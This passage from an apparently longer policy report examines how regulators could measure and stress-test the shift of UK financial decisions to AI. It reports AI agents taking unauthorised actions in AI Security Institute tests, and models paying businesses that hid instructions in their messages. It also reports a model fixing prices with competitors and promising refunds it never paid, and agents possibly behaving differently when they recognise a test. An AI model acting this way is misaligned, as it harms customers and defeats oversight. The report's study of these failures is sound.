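The table compares the three measures from Kulveit and colleagues with three from the FSB. Kulveit and colleagues leave it to future research to find the point at which human influence becomes critically weak, so the readings in the last column are no more than possible starting points.

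| Indicator | Proposed by | Who holds the data | What it would miss | Reading that should prompt action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's share of GDP | Kulveit and colleagues | Statistics offices, if companies report AI separately | Cheap AI that makes many decisions | It rises while labour's share falls, three years in a row |
| Major decisions made by AI | Kulveit and colleagues | Company boards | Directors who approve without judging | A board rejects none of the AI's proposals in a year |
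| Unsupervised AI spending | Kulveit and colleagues | Banks, card networks and wallet providers | Agents that use a customer's own login | It passes 1% of a bank's payments by value, or the bank can't measure it |
| Number of firms using each pre-trained model | FSB | Firms and their suppliers | Different models that learned from the same data | One model supports critical work at a third of the largest banks |
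| Degree of automated decision-making | FSB | Firms, in their system logs | Reviewers who approve everything | A type of decision loses human approval and the board never discussed it |
| Supervisors' findings of weak AI controls | FSB | Regulators | Firms that nobody has inspected | Findings per inspection rise two years in a row |

Nobody can yet measure how AI models affect one another in a market, so the FSB's proxy is the number of firms using each model. If that number is high, many firms could make the same mistake, but they would not necessarily do so, because one bank may use the model to trade and another to summarise emails.

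In July 2026, the FCA's Mills Review recommended that the regulator monitor the shift to autonomous models and strengthen its oversight of the whole system, according to MLex's *UK finance regulator told to prepare for increasingly capable AI* (2026). The FCA also expects firms to have a fallback if their AI fails, The Paypers reports. This suggests a further indicator, which is how long a bank needs to process a day's loan applications without the system. If successive drills take two hours, then a day, then a week, the bank is losing its ability to do the work without AI. Written plans are much weaker evidence than drills. Infosecurity Magazine's *FCA Chief Warns UK Financial Sector Not Ready for Cyber Crisis* covers a speech in which Rathi, the FCA's chief, said that many plans organisations had designed in isolation "fell apart when put into practice" during a crisis exercise in November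 2026.

### When people stop overriding the system

Many banks can easily count how often staff override an AI system, but the count is hard to interpret. At the bakery's bank, loan officers overrode 5% of the system's proposals two years ago and now override 0.5%. The system may have improved, or the officers may have stopped paying attention.

Let e be the share of proposals that are wrong, k the share of wrong proposals that officers catch, and f the share of good proposals that they override by mistake. Then

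override rate = e × k + (1 − e) × f.

If officers never override a good proposal, f is zero and the rate is e × k. The bank handles 10,000 applications a year, and both explanations fit its figures.

| Situation | Wrong proposals (e) | Share caught (k) | Override rate | Wrong proposals that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years ago | 10% | 50% | 5% | 500 |
| Now, if the model improved | 1% | 50% | 0.5% | 50 |
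| Now, if staff became less attentive | 10% | 5% | 0.5% | 950 |

To find out which is true, the bank mixes 100 applications with known errors into the queue over a year, about two a week. Some include a bankruptcy that belongs to someone with the same name, others outdated accounts or an income with an extra zero. The officers know that such tests exist but not which applications are tests, and a separate team makes sure that no test loan is paid out.

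A hundred planted errors are enough to tell the two explanations apart. If the officers still catch half of all errors, they should find about 50, and chance would rarely move the count below 40 or above 60. If they catch only a twentieth, they should find about five and would hardly ever find more than ten.

The result could also fall in between. If the officers find 25, k is about 25% and e is 0.5% divided by 25%, or 2%. The model has become much more accurate, and the officers have become half as good at catching its errors. About 150 wrong proposals now get through each year. That is far fewer than the 500 of two years ago, but more than the 100 that attentive officers would miss. With only 100 tests, these figures are rough, and e could plausibly be between 1.5% and 3%.

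A third explanation is also possible. The system may have been wrong only 1% of the time all along, while the officers used to reject half of its wrong proposals and about 4.5% of its good ones. They would then have overridden about 5% of all proposals, and the rate would have dropped to 0.5% when they stopped rejecting good ones. They would find about 50 planted errors, and the bank would conclude that the model had become ten times better when it hadn't changed. To rule this out, a second team has to check how many overrides were justified in a sample of old and new ones.

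The test covers only errors that someone at the bank thought of, so the officers may do worse on a new kind of fraud, which the bank can check later against defaults and complaints. Planting errors also makes errors easier to find, because people find common errors more easily than rare ones. If the system's own error rate is 1%, adding 100 errors to a queue of 10,000 cases doubles the number of errors. This matters less if the tests are permanent, since the officers then always work under those conditions. Paying officers a bonus for each planted error they find would be a mistake, because they would learn to spot the tests.

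It would be reasonable for the bank to act if the officers found fewer than 40 errors, since a result that low would have less than a 2% chance of occurring if they still caught half of all errors. The bank could then give them more time per case or retrain them, and it should not let the system approve larger loans in the meantime. According to the National Law Review, the FCA asks for meaningful human oversight instead of box-ticking. A test like this would give the bank better evidence of that oversight than an approval rate.

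### Counting failures and near-misses

On 19 October 2026 the FCA said that firms will have to report serious AI failures and near-misses under its existing rules for major incidents. In *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*, its chief data officer, Rusu (2026), called near-miss reporting for agents a regulatory priority, according to Legal 500. Separately, firms have until 18 March 2027 to comply with new rules on reporting operational incidents and reliance on outside suppliers.

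A near-miss is a failure that could have caused harm but didn't. If an AI agent tries to pay a forged invoice for £18,000 and the bank's check on new payees stops the payment, nobody loses money. But the agent is still just as easy to fool, and another bank may not have the check. Near-misses are also more common than disasters, so regulators can learn from them sooner. US aviation has collected reports of near-misses this way since 1976, with pilots reporting their own mistakes confidentially to NASA instead of to the agency that could punish them.

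An opinion piece, Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, suggests that each report should cover the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, how people contained the problem and what harm followed. In the case of the forged invoice, the agent's assignment was to pay existing suppliers, it crossed a boundary by adding a new one, and the evidence would be the log of the files it opened.

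Regulators don't all count the same events. Voluntary guidance that three US agencies published on 16 October defines a "control incident" as a significant action in which a highly capable agent breaches its limits without instructions from its operator or an attacker. The forged invoice would not count, because a fraudster gave the instructions, but a bank could well count it as a near-miss. Participants in a workshop held by NIST, the US standards institute, called for common reporting formats, according to ExecutiveGov.

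The number of reports can rise while the number of failures falls. If firms have 200 near-misses one year and report a tenth of them, the regulator receives 20 reports. If they have 100 the next year and report half, it receives 50. Firms may also fail to notice a failure or prefer not to disclose it. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that AI companies often disclosed their agents' breakouts weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

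Regulators also need to know how much work the agents do. In July 2026, agents took unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 test runs (8%) by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so this rate is weak evidence about agents in banks. A bank could calculate its own rate only if it recorded completed tasks as well as failures.

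Because of these problems, the kind of failure reported is a better trigger for regulatory action than the total number of reports. If three banks report within a month that the same supplier's agent followed instructions hidden in invoices, the FCA should warn every firm that uses the agent, even if total reports are falling.

### What expert forecasts can add

Indicators measure what has already happened, which is a serious weakness if control becomes hard to regain before the figures look alarming. Forecasts can give earlier warning, but their record on AI is mixed. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, who have unusually accurate forecasting records, gave an average probability of 2.3%, and experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Institutional change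 is probably no easier to forecast, and it can take decades to find out who was right.

Short-term forecasts of the indicators would be easier to check. In 2027, for example, a panel might give a 90% probability that a group of banks will issue between 5% and 10% of their small-business loans without human approval a year later. If the true figure is 18%, the change is faster than the panel thought likely, and regulators should find out why. The written forecast also guards against shifting baselines, because it would contradict any later claim that 18% was always the plan.

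Kulveit and colleagues suggest investing in conditional prediction markets, where people bet on what will happen if a policy goes ahead, and the market cancels the bets if it doesn't. Traders might expect people to decide 60% of small-business loans in 2030 if Parliament requires human approval, and 35% if it doesn't. The law itself might account for only part of that gap, because Parliament is more likely to pass it after a lending scandal, and a scandal might lead banks to have people decide more loans even without a law. Forecasters could remove the scandal's influence by estimating what would happen if a coin toss decided whether the law passed. But nobody could settle bets on those estimates, because Parliament won't decide that way.

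## Stress tests, simulations and trials

Regulators and researchers can't observe the same country both with and without a new law, so they use substitutes for that comparison. A stress test estimates how institutions would fare in a specified severe scenario. An agent-based model is a computer simulation of many separate decision-makers interacting, which researchers use to observe the overall outcome. In a trial, people or businesses try out a system on a small scale.

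Slow change can undermine the assumptions behind stress tests, simulations and trials. Stress tests depend on firms knowing how they would behave in a crisis, and simulations depend on the simulated decision-makers behaving enough like real ones. Trials depend on the results for a few users this year also holding for everyone later.

### The first system-wide test

In a stress test, a regulator writes a scenario for how interest rates, share prices and other figures would move. Each firm applies it to the assets and debts it held on a fixed date, calculates its losses and reports what it would do. In a system-wide test, the regulator also checks whether the firms' plans are compatible.

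Suppose pension funds need £10 billion in cash and plan to borrow it from banks, but the banks plan to lend only £4 billion. The funds must sell company bonds to raise the other £6 billion. If each £1 billion of sales lowers bond prices by 0.5%, prices fall by 3%, which neither side had expected. In a second round, the regulator tells the firms about this and asks what they would do now.

The Bank of England (2024) describes its system-wide exploratory scenario, launched in June 2023, as the first exercise of its kind in the world. About 50 banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds, asset managers and clearing houses took part, using their positions on 31 October 2023. The participants accounted for more than 60% of trading in UK government bonds (gilts).

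In the scenario, a geopolitical crisis hits markets for ten business days. Gilt yields rise by 1.15 percentage points, which lowers gilt prices. The extra yield investors demand on sterling company bonds rises by 1.3 points. A mid-sized hedge fund defaults and the UK's credit rating falls. In the first round, funds and insurers worked out their losses and responses day by day, while banks reported how much they would lend and trade. The Bank compared the answers, then asked the firms to reconsider them under a larger shock to company bonds and tighter lending conditions.

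Funds, insurers and other non-banks faced about £94 billion of margin calls, which are demands for cash or securities to cover possible losses on a trade. They met most of them by handing over securities they held in reserve. The gilt market coped, though banks would soon have stopped buying if sales had continued. The corporate bond market suffered a "jump to illiquidity", meaning that sellers suddenly far outnumbered buyers. Many non-banks had also expected to borrow more against their gilts, while banks planned to offer little or no extra lending and in some cases not to renew existing loans, a mismatch that testing one firm at a time would have missed.

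The Bank of England stresses that the exercise was not a forecast and that a different starting date could have changed the results. In October 2023, hedge funds were lending more cash against gilts than they borrowed. By December 2025, they had become net borrowers of £100 billion, according to the Bank's *Financial Stability Report July 2026* (2026). Their borrowing then fell by about 40% by mid-April and was back to about £85 billion by June. If positions can change this much in under three years, we can learn little from today's balance sheets about a crisis ten years from now.

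The speed of selling also matters. Before the Bank intervened in the gilt crisis of autumn 2022, insurers and pension funds had sold about half as many gilts as hedge funds did in spring 2026. But they sold them within a week, while the hedge funds took a month, and the market stopped working properly in 2022. If AI agents help firms sell faster, a test that assumes firms sell at the pace people usually do will underestimate the damage.

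### AI as the shock and AI as the decision-maker

The Bank's second system-wide exercise covers private markets, where funds lend to companies or buy them without using public exchanges. According to the Bank of England's *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026), 46 firms are working through a hypothetical five-year global recession. In the scenario, UK output falls by 4%, inflation and the Bank's interest rate both peak at 7%, shares lose 35% and unemployment reaches 7.5%. Firms again respond in two rounds, and the final report is due in 2027. By 18 November 2026 the Bank was close to publishing interim findings, according to tradingcenter.it's *Bank of England studia il contagio del credito privato* (2026).

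AI plays a small part in this scenario. Supplies of technology hardware run short, AI companies lose value and AI development slows, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). The article, a Bloomberg report from October, cites unnamed sources who said that turmoil caused by AI is one option for the next system-wide exercise. One of them said the Bank had not decided anything.

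Plans are firmer for operational tests, which are voluntary and assess whether firms can keep payments and other services running. The 2026 test covers the failure of a cloud provider, with findings due in summer 2027, according to the Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*. A separate test in 2027 will include threats from frontier AI, the most capable models, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The Bank also planned an exercise for December 2026 in which financial authorities would practise responding to several AI-related incidents at once. The industry body UK Finance says that, in considering AI scenarios, the Bank emphasises disruption at many firms at once and less time to respond.

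Some stress tests estimate the effects of AI-related shocks. LBC's *Rapid AI advances increasing financial stability risks, Bank of England warns* (2026) reports the Bank's estimate that a sharp fall in share prices set off by AI companies could cut UK output by up to 2.2 percentage points. The same method would work for a fall in railway shares, because it does not test how an AI makes decisions. A test of a system that AI runs has to have the AI make the decisions.

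| Exercise | Role of AI | Who responds to the shock |
|---|---|---|
| Private markets, 2025–27 | Its shares fall and its development slows | Staff at the 46 firms |
| Operational test, 2026 | None in the main scenario, a cloud failure | Staff at the participating firms |
| Operational test, 2027 | It makes cyber incidents more dangerous | Staff, as far as the Bank has announced |
| Project Logos | Language models manage portfolios | The models |

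Project Logos comes closest to testing an AI-run system. The Bank of England is working on it with the London centre of the Bank for International Settlements' Innovation Hub, so that central banks can study language-model agents managing portfolios in a simulated market. The need for such tests is growing. In the Bank's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Financial Policy Committee says recent incidents show how hard it is to control agents, both individually and in groups.

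If a pension fund's agents manage its cash, its treasurer can't draw on experience to tell the Bank what they would do in a crisis, so she would have to run them through the scenario. One advantage over asking people is that she can run a copy of an agent 1,000 times with slightly different prices and count how often it sells. But the supplier may have updated the model by the time a real crisis comes, and the agent may behave differently if it recognises that it is in an exercise. The Bank would also have to run many firms' agents together to see how they affect one another.

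### Gong's model of agents in a market

Gong offers a framework for studying such interactions, the Agentic Financial Market Model. It gives each firm that uses AI five inputs between 0 and 1:

- autonomy (A), or how far its agents can act without human approval
- variety (H), or how much its models, data and goals differ from those of others
- coupling (C), or how strongly its agents react to the same signals at the same time as others
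- concentration (V), or how much it depends on suppliers that other firms also use
- visibility (S), or how well the firm and its supervisors can reconstruct and stop what the agents do

In each period, an agent sees the state of the market X, including prices and news, and makes a proposal D. Approval rules and limits then turn the proposal into an action q:

D = g(X; A, H, C, V, S)

q = Λ(D; A, S).

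For example, an agent might propose to sell £10 million of shares and a limit might allow it to sell only £2 million. Two firms with the same model can therefore affect the market very differently. The average correlation between firms' actions, ρ, depends on three of the inputs:

ρ = ψ(C, 1 − H, V).

It rises with coupling and concentration and falls with variety. Gong then adds up the actions, weighted by each firm's size, to get the total order Q, which changes the price. The agents respond to the new price in the next period. The outputs are how well prices reflect information, how well the market absorbs large orders, how much prices swing and how high systemic risk is.

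Gong calls this model an analytical skeleton rather than a calibrated simulation, and leaves functions such as g and ψ open. The model can't produce a figure until someone chooses them, and choices that fit Gong's description can give very different results. If C is 0.8, H is 0.5 and V is 0.4, multiplying C, 1 − H and V gives a correlation of 0.16, while averaging them gives 0.57.

If a regulator then persuades firms to use more varied models and H rises to 0.7, the first correlation drops to about 0.10 and the second to 0.50. For the hundred traders in the earlier example, this reduces the standard deviation of the total order by 21% in the first version but only 6% in the second. The policy could be well worth adopting or nearly useless, and nobody has the data to tell which.

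The same gap affects Gong's most worrying proposition, that systemic risk rises disproportionately when autonomy and concentration grow faster than supervision. This is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the equations. Gong leaves the function for systemic risk unspecified too, so the proposition is an assumption about that function's shape.

### What the event study tests

Gong also studied how share prices reacted to news about what AI agents can do. The sample has 31 companies: eight that sell services for old computer systems, 16 banks, insurers and payment companies that may depend on such systems, and seven large software and infrastructure companies as a control group. For each company, Gong estimated how its shares normally move with the control group and calculated

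abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × control group's return).

The clearest reaction came around 24 February 2026, after Anthropic promoted its AI for modernising programs in COBOL, an old programming language that many banks still use. Over three days, the service companies lost 6.4% and the financial companies 2.6% relative to their normal pattern. Most of these losses came on 23 February, the day before the event date, when CNBC covered the story. From 24 February onwards, the service companies lost another 0.9% and the financial companies gained 0.3%.

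Gong found that service companies did 2.6 points worse than the others after controlling for how often each company's filings mentioned old technology and whether it was in finance. The difference narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance (t = −1.95). The control group is also imperfect because it includes Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce, whose shares also react to AI news. The pattern changed after another Anthropic publication in March, when the service companies barely moved and the financial companies lost about 3%.

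The study offers some evidence that investors expect AI agents to hurt some businesses more than others. As Gong says, it doesn't test whether agents herd, whether variety makes markets calmer or whether supervision reduces risk, because it observes no agents.

### Checking simulations that use language models

A simulation can use a language model in place of Gong's open function g. Researchers then don't have to write down how a trader decides, but they do have to show that the model's choices resemble those of the traders they want to study. Simulations differ widely in how they attempt this. Lopez-Lira assigned models simple roles, such as value investor. TwinMarket, a 2025 simulation, based its agents on real users of a Chinese investment platform and let the agents exchange posts as well as trade.

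One way to test a simulation is to check whether its prices show patterns known from real markets. For instance, large moves are much more common than a bell curve implies, and turbulent days tend to follow each other. If daily returns had a standard deviation of 1% and followed a bell curve, the market would fall by 5% or more about once in 14,000 years. The US market did so four times in March 2020 alone. A simulation that never produces such days is missing something important. But borrowing, copying other traders and reacting slowly to news can all cause them, so a simulation can match the pattern for the wrong reason.

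Researchers should also vary the model and the prompt. A crash that occurs in 18 of 20 combinations of models and prompts probably comes from the market's rules, while one that occurs in only three may come from a quirk of one model. In the Federal Reserve experiment, telling the models to maximise profit made traders that had never followed the crowd do so often.

The hardest check is whether models can predict data they have not seen. A language model that "forecasts" the crash of 2008 may just be reproducing its training data. In 2025 Alejandro Lopez-Lira, Yuehua Tang and Mingyin Zhu showed that models can recall exact values of economic and market data from before their training ended. Lingfei Qian and colleagues avoided this problem in *When Agents Trade*, also from 2025, by having agents trade shares and cryptocurrencies on live data. They found that the software around the model affected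 the results more than the choice of model did. Live tests are fair, but they may run for months without a crisis, which is what regulators most want to predict.

Simulations without language models sometimes predict well. In 2023 Sebastian Poledna and colleagues published an agent-based model of Austria's economy that forecast output and other totals about as accurately as standard economic models. But its forecasts covered a few years at most, and Austria's institutions changed little in that time.

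### Shops and markets run by agents

Magentic Marketplace, published in November 2025 by Microsoft researchers and their colleagues, describes an artificial market in which some AI agents shopped on behalf of customers and others sold on behalf of businesses. In a typical run, agents for 100 customers looked for restaurants or home repairs among 300 businesses, exchanged messages with them and paid with simulated money. The researchers scored each market by the total value customers placed on what they got, minus what they paid.

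With very good search results, the best models came close to the highest possible score. But when agents received up to 100 search results instead of three, GPT-5's score fell from about 2,000 to 1,400 and Claude Sonnet 4's from about 1,800 to 600. Agents also tended to accept the first offer, which made a quick reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as good quality. Some models sent all their payments to businesses that hid instructions in their messages. If the bakery's agent shopped for a loan this way, the lender that answered within a minute might win even with a higher interest rate, and slower banks would have another reason to drop human review.

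In Project Vend, a real-world trial that Anthropic ran with the company Andon Labs, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. It chose products, set prices and dealt with customers while people restocked the shelves. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to less than $800. Claude ignored an offer of $100 for soft drinks worth $15, sold metal cubes for less than they cost and told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist.

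A second phase, reported in December 2025, used newer models, better software for tracking customers and stock, and an AI "chief executive" to supervise the shopkeeper. Weeks with losses became rare. Anthropic attributed much of the improvement to fixed procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The AI supervisor helped less, approving requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. The shopkeeper was also ready to buy onions in advance at a fixed price until an employee pointed out that US law has banned onion futures since 1958. For a bank, these results are better evidence for limits and procedures than for having one AI system check another.

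In Project Deal, which Anthropic ran in December 2025 and published in April 2026, 69 employees had Claude buy and sell belongings for them, with a budget of $100 each. The agents negotiated with one another and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Anthropic also ran versions in which some people had its strongest model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, and others had the smaller Haiku 4.5. People with the stronger model got better deals, but those with the weaker one didn't notice their disadvantage. The stakes were low and everyone worked for the same company. Still, if the same thing happened with loans, a bakery with a weaker agent could overpay for years without noticing, and neither complaints nor surveys would reveal the problem.

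Agents may also behave differently when they know they are in a simulation. In February 2026 Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6, told to make as much money as possible from a simulated vending business, had agreed on prices with its competitors and promised refunds it never paid. The model seemed to realise that the business was simulated, so the result doesn't show what it would do with real customers.

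### Tests under a regulator's supervision

A regulatory sandbox lets a firm test a product under supervision, often with a limited number of real customers. The FCA has run one since 2016. In December 2025 a first group of firms, including NatWest, Monzo and Santander, joined its AI Live Testing programme, in which the FCA and technical experts help them test AI before or during its use with customers. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority chose 27 uses of generative AI by 20 banks for the second round of its sandbox.

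The best-known evidence on sandboxes is about fundraising, not safety. Giulio Cornelli and colleagues found that firms in the FCA's original sandbox raised about 15% more capital after joining than similar firms that had not yet joined. Investors may have seen acceptance as a sign of quality.

Sandboxes are also too small to find rare errors. If an AI system makes a disastrous decision for one customer in 10,000, a trial with 2,000 customers has an 82% chance of missing the problem. And the firms that volunteer for extra supervision are probably more careful than the rest.

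### Ten years of AI-run lending

Suppose AI makes 10% of a country's decisions on small-business loans today, and a regulator wants to estimate its share in ten years. A simple simulation could assume that banks copy one another, so that adoption starts slowly, speeds up and levels off. If the ratio of AI's decisions to people's decisions grows by 10% a year, AI will make 22% of decisions in ten years. At 25% a year it will make 51%, and at 50% a year, 87%.

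After one year, AI's share would be 10.9%, 12.2% or 14.3%. A survey that changed its definitions or lost a few large banks as respondents could easily hide differences this small. The regulator might therefore need several years of consistent data to tell a modest change from a near-complete handover.

A trial could provide better evidence on the quality of the loans. A bank could randomly assign applications to its AI system or its loan officers until each had made 5,000 loans. If 3% of the AI's loans and 4% of the officers' loans defaulted, the AI's true default rate would probably be between 0.3 and 1.7 percentage points lower. A stress test could then estimate what would happen in a recession. In the first round, the banks might plan to cut their £10 billion of new loans by 20%. If the second round showed that these cuts would bankrupt some of their existing borrowers, the banks might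 raise the cut to 30%.

| Method | What the regulator learns | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | AI makes between 22% and 87% of decisions in ten years | How banks copy one another, and today's law |
| Trial | AI's loans default less often at one bank | The economy, other banks and the bank's own staff stay much the same |
| Stress test | A recession removes £3 billion of new loans | How far AI has spread, and that banks know what their systems would do |

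The regulator could combine the methods, for example by repeating the stress test with AI's share set at 22%, 51% and 87%. This would be more useful than a single forecast. But none of the three would show how law, skills and political power might change in the meantime.

The loss of skills is the easiest of these to add. If the bank has 100 loan officers who can each assess 14 applications a day, they could take over all 1,400 daily applications if the AI failed today. If a tenth of the officers leave each year and the bank doesn't replace them, about 35 will remain after ten years, enough for only 490 applications a day. The bank would still pass a stress test that assumes today's staff. The regulator can assume 35 officers instead, but it can't yet test how well they will judge a loan after ten years of seeing mostly unusual cases.

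Changes in the law are harder to predict. If Parliament has a 2% chance each year of requiring human approval for business loans, the chance that it does so within ten years is 18%, and if the yearly chance is 5%, this rises to 40%. Banks can estimate defaults from records of many thousands of loans, but Parliament has passed too few laws of this kind for researchers to tell which figure is closer. The chance would also depend on how far AI had spread and whether there had been a lending scandal. Researchers could add simulated politicians to an agent-based model, but they would have to invent most of the rules those politicians follow.

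Changes in political power are even harder to test, because the exercises mostly leave out the people who might gain or lose it. The 46 participants in the private-markets exercise are banks, insurers, pension funds and other investors. They can report how much they would lend in a recession, but none of them represents borrowers, workers or voters, who might respond by demanding new rules. The exercise also assumes that the Bank of England can get honest answers and act on them. By the tenth year of a move to AI-run lending, its ability to do so might depend on a few AI suppliers, which could have enough influence to shape the rules.
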